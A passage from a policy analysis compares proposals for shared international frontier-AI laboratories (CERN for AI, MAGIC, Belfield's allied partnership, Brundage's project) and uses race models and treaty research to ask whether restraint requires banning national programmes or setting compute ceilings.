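The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a more detailed design for a European institution in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The institution would develop general-purpose AI that people can trust, and is meant to strengthen Europe's economy and security. Its first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would need €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres.

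Two of the think tank's researchers, Reddel and Pataki, stated the purpose more bluntly in an earlier article, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, warning that this might be the EU's last chance to catch up with foreign developers. They wanted about 200,000 of Nvidia's most powerful processors, spread over at most five sites.

Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would see only the less sensitive part. Both might have to meet standards on democracy and the rule of law. None of these conditions concerns a member's own frontier models. The other members could suspend a country's vote, restrict its access or expel it. The offences that Petropoulos and colleagues mention are passing technology to outsiders without permission and deliberately obstructing the institution's mission. A national laboratory could do serious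 damage by hiring away the institution's best researchers, but the country's government could honestly say that it had not meant to obstruct the mission.

The institution would also license models to trusted companies and rent out spare computing power. It might therefore help members' own developers more than it hinders them.

### What the European Commission has funded

The EU has so far funded a much smaller project. In February 2026 the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge with EuroHPC, a partnership that buys and runs supercomputers for the EU and participating governments. The challenge funds one project to train a frontier model, with the aim of closing Europe's strategic gap in high-end AI (EuroHPC JU, 2026). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the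 winner*, 2026). EUROPA is to build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages. The model will have more than 400 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*.

The winner gets computing time, up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for one year according to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. Jupiter, a EuroHPC machine in Germany, has 24,000 chips. If EuroHPC had five times as many in total, the winner could use about 3,000 of them. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a realistic rate for such hardware, they would perform about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations in a year, only about twice GPT-4's training compute.

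The organisers hoped for European models that could outperform the world's best, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). That seems unachievable with this much computing, unless the consortium has much more of its own or finds a far more efficient method.

The European Commission's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* describes a further call, under the EU's research programme, to fund a state-of-the-art model that is also safe and efficient. Applications opened on 23 November 2026, according to Ideal-ist, a service for applicants. The Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* gives the wider initiative's aims as competitiveness, sovereignty and security in trustworthy AI, and does not list slowing development among them.

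Germany runs a separate competition through SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation. SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* offers up to ten teams as much as €25 million each, with teams eliminated after every round. After two years, SPRIND will support up to three remaining teams in raising as much as €1 billion each and starting frontier laboratories. It is looking for laboratories across Europe. Like ESA's members, Germany can support a shared effort and still run its own programme in the same field.

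### MAGIC, a single laboratory and a worldwide ban

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on all other such projects, whether private or national, including the national projects that the European proposals leave open. They want to restrict development itself because a model might gain dangerous abilities during training, before anyone could test a finished product.

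Members would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a set size, and would check each other's enforcement. In the longer run, they would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, designs or manufacturing equipment to countries outside the agreement or to members that broke the rules.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so the ban would also cover new models no larger than some that already existed. On the estimate above, EUROPA could reach about forty times the limit, so EU countries could not join MAGIC on these terms and keep their own project. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers build the same abilities with less compute. If that progress went far enough, compute would stop being a useful measure.

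Enforcement would be weakest against member governments. Blocking orders work on companies that rent computers from somebody else, but a government that trained a model on its own supercomputer would have to report itself, or other members would have to catch it. Hausenloy and colleagues compare the checks to proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, the agency that inspects nuclear sites, but they say little about how inspections would work. Cutting off chips would be a severe penalty for most countries, but not for the United States, whose companies design them.

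MAGIC's scientists would also sign agreements not to work on similar AI projects after leaving. They therefore could not use their experience in national programmes, as the French and German firms that built Symphonie together could when they built national television satellites. Members could still develop narrow AI for particular tasks, but they would lack the computers and experienced people to keep a frontier programme of their own as a hedge.

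The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make provably safe ones. If it failed, it would stop until somebody made a breakthrough. Membership would be open to every country, perhaps with the United States and China as joint sponsors, but fewer countries would take part in the most sensitive research. Many members would therefore give up their own work and receive a share of the results, but have no place in the laboratory.

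Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risks from AI, combines the same consortium with a global cap on compute. It argues that the cap would let researchers study dangerous systems without having to race anyone. Forethought's Intelsat-style project would also have a monopoly.

### An allied partnership that buys up the chips

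Belfield proposes reaching a similar position gradually. The United States, its allies and leading AI and chip companies would run a pilot project, then build larger computing clusters if it went well. He suggests Britain and other European allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as members. He would exclude China because of the risk of espionage and theft.

The partnership would take in the remaining national and private frontier projects only in the fourth of its five phases. Belfield says this would not mean "banning" private developers. Instead, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, for a set period. When the partnership moved on to the next generation, companies and public agencies with a licence could have the older chips. A member could still build models, but not at the frontier, so for a government that wanted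 its own frontier programme, the effect would be much the same as a ban.

He would combine the partnership with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the newest chips only if an international agency had certified their rules on frontier AI. The chips might also include controls, such as one that would block a large training run until several parties had approved it cryptographically. Each of those parties could then veto a run, whereas ESA's Council cannot veto national satellites.

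The restrictions would bind the allies more tightly than the United States. The clusters would probably be on American soil, with American agencies guarding them, and the American government would make the main decisions after consulting the allies. If the partnership broke up, only the United States would still have a frontier programme.

Belfield thinks the allies would have some bargaining power, because they supply essential chip-making equipment, chips and researchers. They could threaten to start a joint project without the Americans. Italy rescued Vega with a similar threat, but it did not depend on France for its defence the way Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States. Belfield accepts that this dependence makes their threat less credible.

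He ranks the allied project above purely private and purely national ones on five of seven tests, including safety and the risk of conflict. He ranks it second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he does not claim that they settle the matter. He admits that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power and could discourage different approaches.

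### Brundage's civilian project

Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, leaves more undecided in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He outlines a civilian project that would first build secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, then develop AI well beyond human ability and share the benefits worldwide. The United States and close allies would join early, along with countries that supply chip-making technology. He hopes every country will eventually take part, and thinks the project can't put off the question of China for long.

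Members would pool their resources in small steps. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, wait for another to match it, and then raise its share to 3%. Governments could make promises that take effect only once enough others have made the same promise. For the first few years, members would therefore keep most of their capability outside the project, as ESA's large members do.

Brundage writes that competing with the project "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far the project had progressed. Some countries would probably not join at first, and international law might not stop them from developing frontier AI. Members would monitor these countries through their intelligence services and try to stay ahead by having more computers and limiting how many of their own staff knew each technical secret. Brundage is unsure whether the project should include military AI. ESA's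 Annex IV excludes military projects.

He does see a danger in members' own programmes. A country could use its vote to slow the shared project while its own secret programme caught up. To prevent this, he suggests that randomly chosen people make some of the decisions. That would stop the country from abusing its vote, but the secret programme could carry on.

Brundage hopes that a large lead would give the project time to be careful. If safety work fell behind, the project could slow down, but only until outsiders began to catch up, and he accepts that his plan does not solve this problem by itself. He also expects AI to advance faster once members pool their computers to build more capable models. The project would give members more control over AI development but might not slow it overall.

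### "One more laboratory"

Critics say a shared laboratory would only add a competitor unless someone made the others pause. American and Chinese companies would have no new reason to be careful, and the newcomer would start two or three generations behind. These critics think AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforced rules than from a lack of research. They want governments to agree on limits for all developers and then create an agency to check compliance. They would welcome a project that merged the leading companies and stopped everyone else, but they think it has almost no chance of happening, and they expect any realistic project to do little for safety.

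The sums support the point about falling behind. The Centre for Future Generations wants €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Much of that pays for serving customers, so the gap in spending on training is smaller than these figures suggest, but still large.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful. Even if it came second or third, members would have a model that nobody could take away, more skilled people at home and a stronger position in negotiations. This is a good answer to the objection that the money would be wasted, but it doesn't address the objection about safety, because a laboratory can be worth its cost to its members and still add another competitor to the race.

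They also argue that a responsible project would attract researchers who dislike how companies develop AI, so companies would have to behave better to keep them. Reddel and Pataki add that companies put far more effort into capability than into safety, which would let a public laboratory overtake them in safety research. This is plausible because some safety research does not need the largest models. But Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a safety method that gets more ability out of small models could make the largest ones much more powerful if it spread.

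The objection is weaker against Belfield's and Brundage's projects, because they would start from the companies already in the lead. Brundage thinks companies might join to avoid nationalisation or much harsher regulation. That is more plausible for a company that is falling behind than for the leader. MAGIC would avoid the objection entirely, since it would have no competitors, but only if the moratorium held.

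### Purpose and exclusivity

| Project | Main purpose | Can members run their own frontier programme? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge-power partnership | Catch up | Yes | None |
| CERN for AI | Catch up with trustworthy models | Yes, no membership rule against it | Expulsion, but for other offences |
| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Catch up | Yes, as Germany does | None |
| Brundage's civilian project | Develop powerful AI safely | Undecided | Intelligence gathering and a technical lead |
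| Belfield's allied partnership | Control development and stay ahead of China | In effect no, from the fourth phase | Control of chip sales |
| MAGIC | Prevent unsafe development | No | National laws, mutual checks and export controls |

The exclusivity of a proposed project mostly corresponds to its purpose. Projects meant to help members catch up leave them free to run their own programmes, while Belfield's partnership and MAGIC, which are meant to control development, do not.

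Brundage's project is a partial exception, because he wants more control but has not decided on a ban. Exclusivity serves both purposes of Belfield's project, because concentrating the newest chips in one project would make development easier to supervise and help the United States and its allies keep their lead.

Six projects are a small sample, and the people behind them have influenced each other. Brundage thanks Hausenloy and Belfield for comments on his draft, and Petropoulos and colleagues thank Brundage and Belfield. Only the Grand Challenge has gone beyond a proposal, so nobody has seen how a government would respond if asked to give up its own AI project for a shared one.

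## Would restraint require a ban on national frontier AI?

Belfield's partnership and MAGIC would both end their members' own frontier programmes. The main argument for doing so comes from critics, who say a shared laboratory would otherwise just add a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a mathematical model that can be used to test this argument.

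### A race with eight, nine or six teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. It has four main terms:

- The number of teams is $n$.
- A team's capability, $c$, is how quickly it could build the AI without taking precautions. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$.
- A team's safety effort, $s$, runs from 0 to 1. It equals the chance that the team's AI will not cause a disaster.
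- Enmity, $e$, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1 - e$ and a disaster at 0.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

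$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, the team takes every precaution. Safety falls as the number of teams, $n$, rises because a team with many rivals would rarely win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

Suppose three governments, each with a frontier programme, are considering a shared project, while outsiders have five programmes. The table gives the risk of disaster for $e = 1$ and $\mu = 3$. These values are invented, so only the differences between the rows matter.

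| Arrangement | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared project | 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| Shared project added to the members' three | 9 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| Shared project absorbs two, and one government stays out | 7 | 57.1% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Shared project absorbs all three | 6 | 50.0% | 57.1% | 59.7% |

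Adding a shared project alongside the members' own programmes raises the risk slightly, while absorbing those programmes into it lowers the risk by 8 to 12 percentage points. Even if a ban on national programmes drove one of the three governments away, the risk would be lower than under a project that allowed them and kept all three governments. Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers for this reason.

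The paper notes an exception. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. This hardly affects the choice between six teams and nine. At full enmity, nine teams are safer than six only if $\mu$ is above about 18, where the risk is about 0.02% with either number.

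### What the count leaves out

Merging three laboratories would reduce the number of teams, but the merged team would probably also be stronger than each laboratory was alone, because it would pool their chips and staff. The model leaves this out and treats the merged team like any other.

A merger can raise the risk of disaster by narrowing the leading team's lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model. When all teams know each other's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leading team is outside the merger and has a capability of 2.8, while its nearest rival has 2.0. At full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.8. If three weak national teams then merge into one with a capability of 2.6, the leader's lead and safety level both fall to 0.2. The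 number of teams drops from eight to six, but the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. A shared project meant to help mid-sized countries catch up could have this effect even if it banned every national programme.

When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk depends on the enmity between teams ($e$) multiplied by the number of teams ($n$), so nine teams with an enmity of two-thirds are as safe as six with an enmity of 1. Governments might therefore reduce the danger by sharing the gains from winning instead of closing laboratories.

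Bova and colleagues study an arrangement of this kind, in which developers promise to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the winner gave away half, and every team valued those causes as highly as its own profits, enmity would halve. In the nine-team race above, the risk would fall from 67% to 33%, compared with 50% under a ban with six teams. But the outsiders would have to make the same promise, and a company that had just built the most powerful AI in the world might be strong enough to break it.

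### Could developers hold back without a ban?

The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another, whereas real developers can watch their rivals. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

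Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each permanently stop development. If each firm immediately sees when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until there is a disaster. But finding out faster does not always help, because firms that only partly trust each other may then each wait for proof that the other has stopped.

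Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is low but keep pace with safety research if it is high, even without a government requiring it. In between, either outcome is possible, and much depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

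Their restraint has limits, because each firm counts only its own lost profits. Two firms do better by keeping pace together than by racing together when

$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, $g$ is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and $\alpha-\beta$ is how fast profits grow when both firms advance at top speed. If profits grow 20% a year at top speed and safety research moves at half that speed, the firms gain from racing until the risk reaches 10% a year. The public would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

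These papers also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In the 2013 model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks, because the leader can see a rival close behind. Fudenberg and Koh find that holding back is harder for firms when they can hide what they have built, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. The difference comes mainly from whether rivals can respond. Information about a rival's progress is more useful to a government that can slow down in return than to one that has already committed. Racing also encourages secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), so this kind of restraint gets harder the longer developers put it off.

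Governments face a similar choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper finds that a pause can serve both states' interests if losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough compared with losing the race. It is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

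In one scenario, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, but the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. A shared project of mid-sized countries would be in the same position as the trailing state. Promises from the leading developers would not be enough if the countries trailing them treated a pause as an opportunity.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, players race however large the shared disaster would be. This makes sense if a state thinks it can't change the risk. The state would suffer the disaster no matter who caused it, so the size of the loss gives it no reason to stop. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader that pauses may still win with a safe system, so its pause does reduce the risk.

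Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), more than 300 people played in pairs. Each round, a player could advance 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum chance from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In a later analysis of the data, they found that players took more risks when they were behind and when their opponent had just taken a risk.

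The setback affected only the player, so the experiment doesn't test how people treat a danger to everyone, and the players weren't governments. But if governments react the same way, a member that gave up its own laboratory and then watched outsiders pull ahead would be under strong pressure to start again.

### The price of joining

ESA requires its members to give up very little control over their national programmes, which made it easy to join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. By this measure, Annex IV is shallow and a ban on national frontier AI would be very deep, at least for a country that has a programme or wants one.

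Deep agreements need stronger enforcement because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can hold them to a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't hold them to a cut of more than about 37%.

States know this and tend to choose treaties they can keep, so a good record of compliance may only mean that a treaty required little. Downs and colleagues compare this to school orchestras that rarely rehearse but make few mistakes because they play easy pieces. The SALT II agreement limited American and Soviet nuclear launchers but let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads rise by 40%. An AI treaty could also require little. Belfield thought a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP possible by 2030, so governments could announce a ceiling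 of $10^{29}$ without slowing anyone down for years.

A strict agreement might also attract fewer members. Downs and colleagues raised this possibility but did not know whether the trade-off was real. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested it on more than 200 environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on ratification. Offers of money or technical help attracted more members.

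This suggests that a government might object more to closing its laboratory than to letting inspectors in, and that guaranteed access to the shared model could win some governments over. But the evidence is limited to treaties that governments managed to agree on. Bernauer and colleagues accept that some of the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty. A study of this kind would leave out the Baruch Plan, for instance.

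*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, also reports little support for the trade-off in comparisons between agreements. It cites Gilligan's 2004 argument that the trade-off should disappear when members can set their policies at different levels. ESA's optional programmes allow this; Italy, for example, can stay out of a rocket programme that Germany pays for. A ban on national frontier AI cannot allow it, because the ban sets the same limit for everyone and a single exemption could defeat it.

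A ban would also leave members without a fallback. The earlier arithmetic showed that a fallback is worth most when the shared project is likely to fail, and a shared AI laboratory could fail members in ways that a rocket programme can't. One state might take control of it, as the United States could in Belfield's partnership. The other members would already have closed the laboratories that could have built another frontier model.

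Members could reduce the risk of capture by keeping copies of the model and some of the computers in several countries, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for atomic plants. A member that the others cut off could then keep using the model. But it could also develop the model further on its own, so greater protection against capture makes it easier for a member to break the ban.

### How AI differs from space

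ESA never needed to ban national satellites because a second satellite rarely endangers anyone. It may waste money or take customers from a shared system, and governments can settle most of the physical problems, such as radio interference, by co-ordinating. The owner bears most of the cost of a wasteful satellite, so ESA could leave the decision to the owner. A second frontier model might endanger people in every country, including those that had no part in building it, and might push other developers to take more risks, so the same reasoning doesn't justify leaving that decision to one country.

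Satellites are also hard to copy and easy to track once they are in orbit. A trained AI model is a set of files that a thief could copy without the owner noticing, and a government that had never trained a frontier model could then run one. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. A ban on training would not prevent theft, though it would leave fewer models to steal.

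The largest difference is who does the work. European governments paid for their national satellites and could have stopped them by cutting funding, whereas private companies in the United States and China build most frontier models. At the end of September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, first on its Intelligence Index with 58 points. Chinese companies led among models that anyone can download, and SiliconANGLE reported that month that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its best one. The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, was not among the leaders in either group, and some critics of a European laboratory consider Mistral generations behind.

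A ban among European governments would therefore bind Mistral, the EUROPA consortium and perhaps a few others. The five outsiders would carry on as before. In the race model, the ban would remove teams that were unlikely to win, so the fall from eight teams to six would overstate its effect.

Leading American companies have sometimes slowed down, but by their own choice. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September Amodei called on companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so safety work could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rivals supported him. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Any of these companies can change its mind, and none of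 the promises covers China.

### Four possible rules

A shared project could choose something between ESA's freedom and a complete ban.

| Rule | What it would prevent | What others must check | Who would probably accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification before training, as in Annex IV | Surprises | That the list of large training runs is complete | Most governments |
| A duty to open projects to partners | One member keeping a lead to itself | That partners get real access to the work and the results | Countries that are behind |
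| A ceiling on training compute | Larger training runs by any country that signs | How the owners of large chip clusters use them | Governments that fear a disaster more than losing a lead |
| A full ban with inspection | All frontier training outside the shared project | That there are no hidden sites | Few, unless the leading countries also join |

Notification would be fairly easy to arrange. Belfield points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does one or two a year, planned well in advance. Regulators could later ask for a risk assessment, or require approval before training starts, as they do for rocket launches. Notification alone would not slow anyone down, but it could help governments that want to hold back together, because each would learn sooner if another had broken its commitment.

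A duty to open projects would go further than Annex IV, which lets a government proceed alone if no partner accepts its terms. If partners shared the results, they would have less to fear from the project's success, so hostility would fall. But every partner that could copy the model would give thieves another place to steal it from. The leading countries would also give away what they had spent the most to get. France's experience with SPOT shows that an open invitation may attract few partners anyway.

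A compute ceiling would let governments keep their laboratories and engineers and train smaller models, which would preserve much of their hedge. The main objection would come from whoever was ahead, because a ceiling that stopped the leader where it was would allow everyone else to catch up. To accept it, the leader would have to decide that safety was worth losing its advantage.

The strongest reason to prefer a full ban to a ceiling is that other countries would have more time to notice and respond if a member left. A country that had kept its laboratory under a ceiling agreement could start a larger training run within weeks of leaving. Under a ban, it would have closed the laboratory and handed over the chips, so it would need to rebuild first. But closing the laboratories would also leave members without their own to fall back on.

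### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors could check a compute ceiling by counting chips. The lower the ceiling, the smaller the cluster they would have to find. The table assumes 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, as in the earlier estimate for EUROPA.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in three months | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ | about 32,000 | about 8,000 |
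| $10^{25}$ | about 3,200 | about 800 |
| $10^{24}$, as MAGIC proposes | about 320 | about 80 |

A building with 32,000 of these chips uses a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide, but eighty would fit in a room, so the stricter ceiling is much harder to check. Any ceiling also becomes harder to check as methods improve, because governments have to lower it to keep models at the same level. If developers halved the compute they needed each year, governments would have to cut a ceiling of $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ after just over three years.

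In the checks Belfield describes, each advanced chip would have an identity number in a register, and its owner would report any sale. Data centres would send auditors anonymous reports on how much they used their chips. Auditors could also send a coded query to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would then visit to compare the chips with the register and look for tampering.

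These checks would show whether a chip was busy, but not what it was doing. A company serving millions of customers could look much like one training a model, so inspectors would need records of the work itself, which companies would want to keep secret. Chips made before the register existed might be missing from it. Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites, and Belfield accepts that better methods for this would undermine his approach.

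The regulation of oil tankers offers some encouragement. Downs and colleagues describe how governments tried for decades to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, where hardly anyone could see it happen. Compliance became almost perfect after a 1978 agreement required tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, and officials could detain a ship without them, which could cost it $20,000 a day. Chips could serve the same purpose as the ballast tanks if governments were willing to withhold them from countries that cheated, though this would hardly deter the United States.

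Most of Belfield's system was still a proposal when he wrote in 2024, and much of it apparently still has to be built. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. Existing methods could probably check notifications and large clusters, but proving that a country had no small, secret programme would be much harder.

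### Would a ceiling make the shared project unnecessary?

If every country with advanced chips accepted a limit on AI development and let inspectors check compliance, that limit would provide the restraint. Governments would need an inspectorate but not a shared laboratory. National AI programmes could continue below the limit, as national satellite programmes do alongside ESA. A ban on them would be necessary only if inspectors could not detect a breach in time.

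A shared laboratory could still make the ceiling easier to accept or enforce. Countries might be more willing to sign if they got a good model in return, just as offers of help attracted members to environmental treaties. Inspectors would also benefit from working with people who build large models and know how someone might hide one.

However, some form of ban would be part of the design if the shared laboratory may go above the ceiling, as MAGIC's could, because its members would need to stop everyone else from following. They would also rely on one laboratory to be careful, with no other at the same level to check its work.

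Neither a ceiling nor a ban would do much to slow frontier AI development if the group adopting it left out the United States and China. Such a group could build a shared model for its own use and let its members run national programmes, as ESA does. If its members accepted a ban before the leading countries accepted a limit, they would give up their own programmes for little extra safety.
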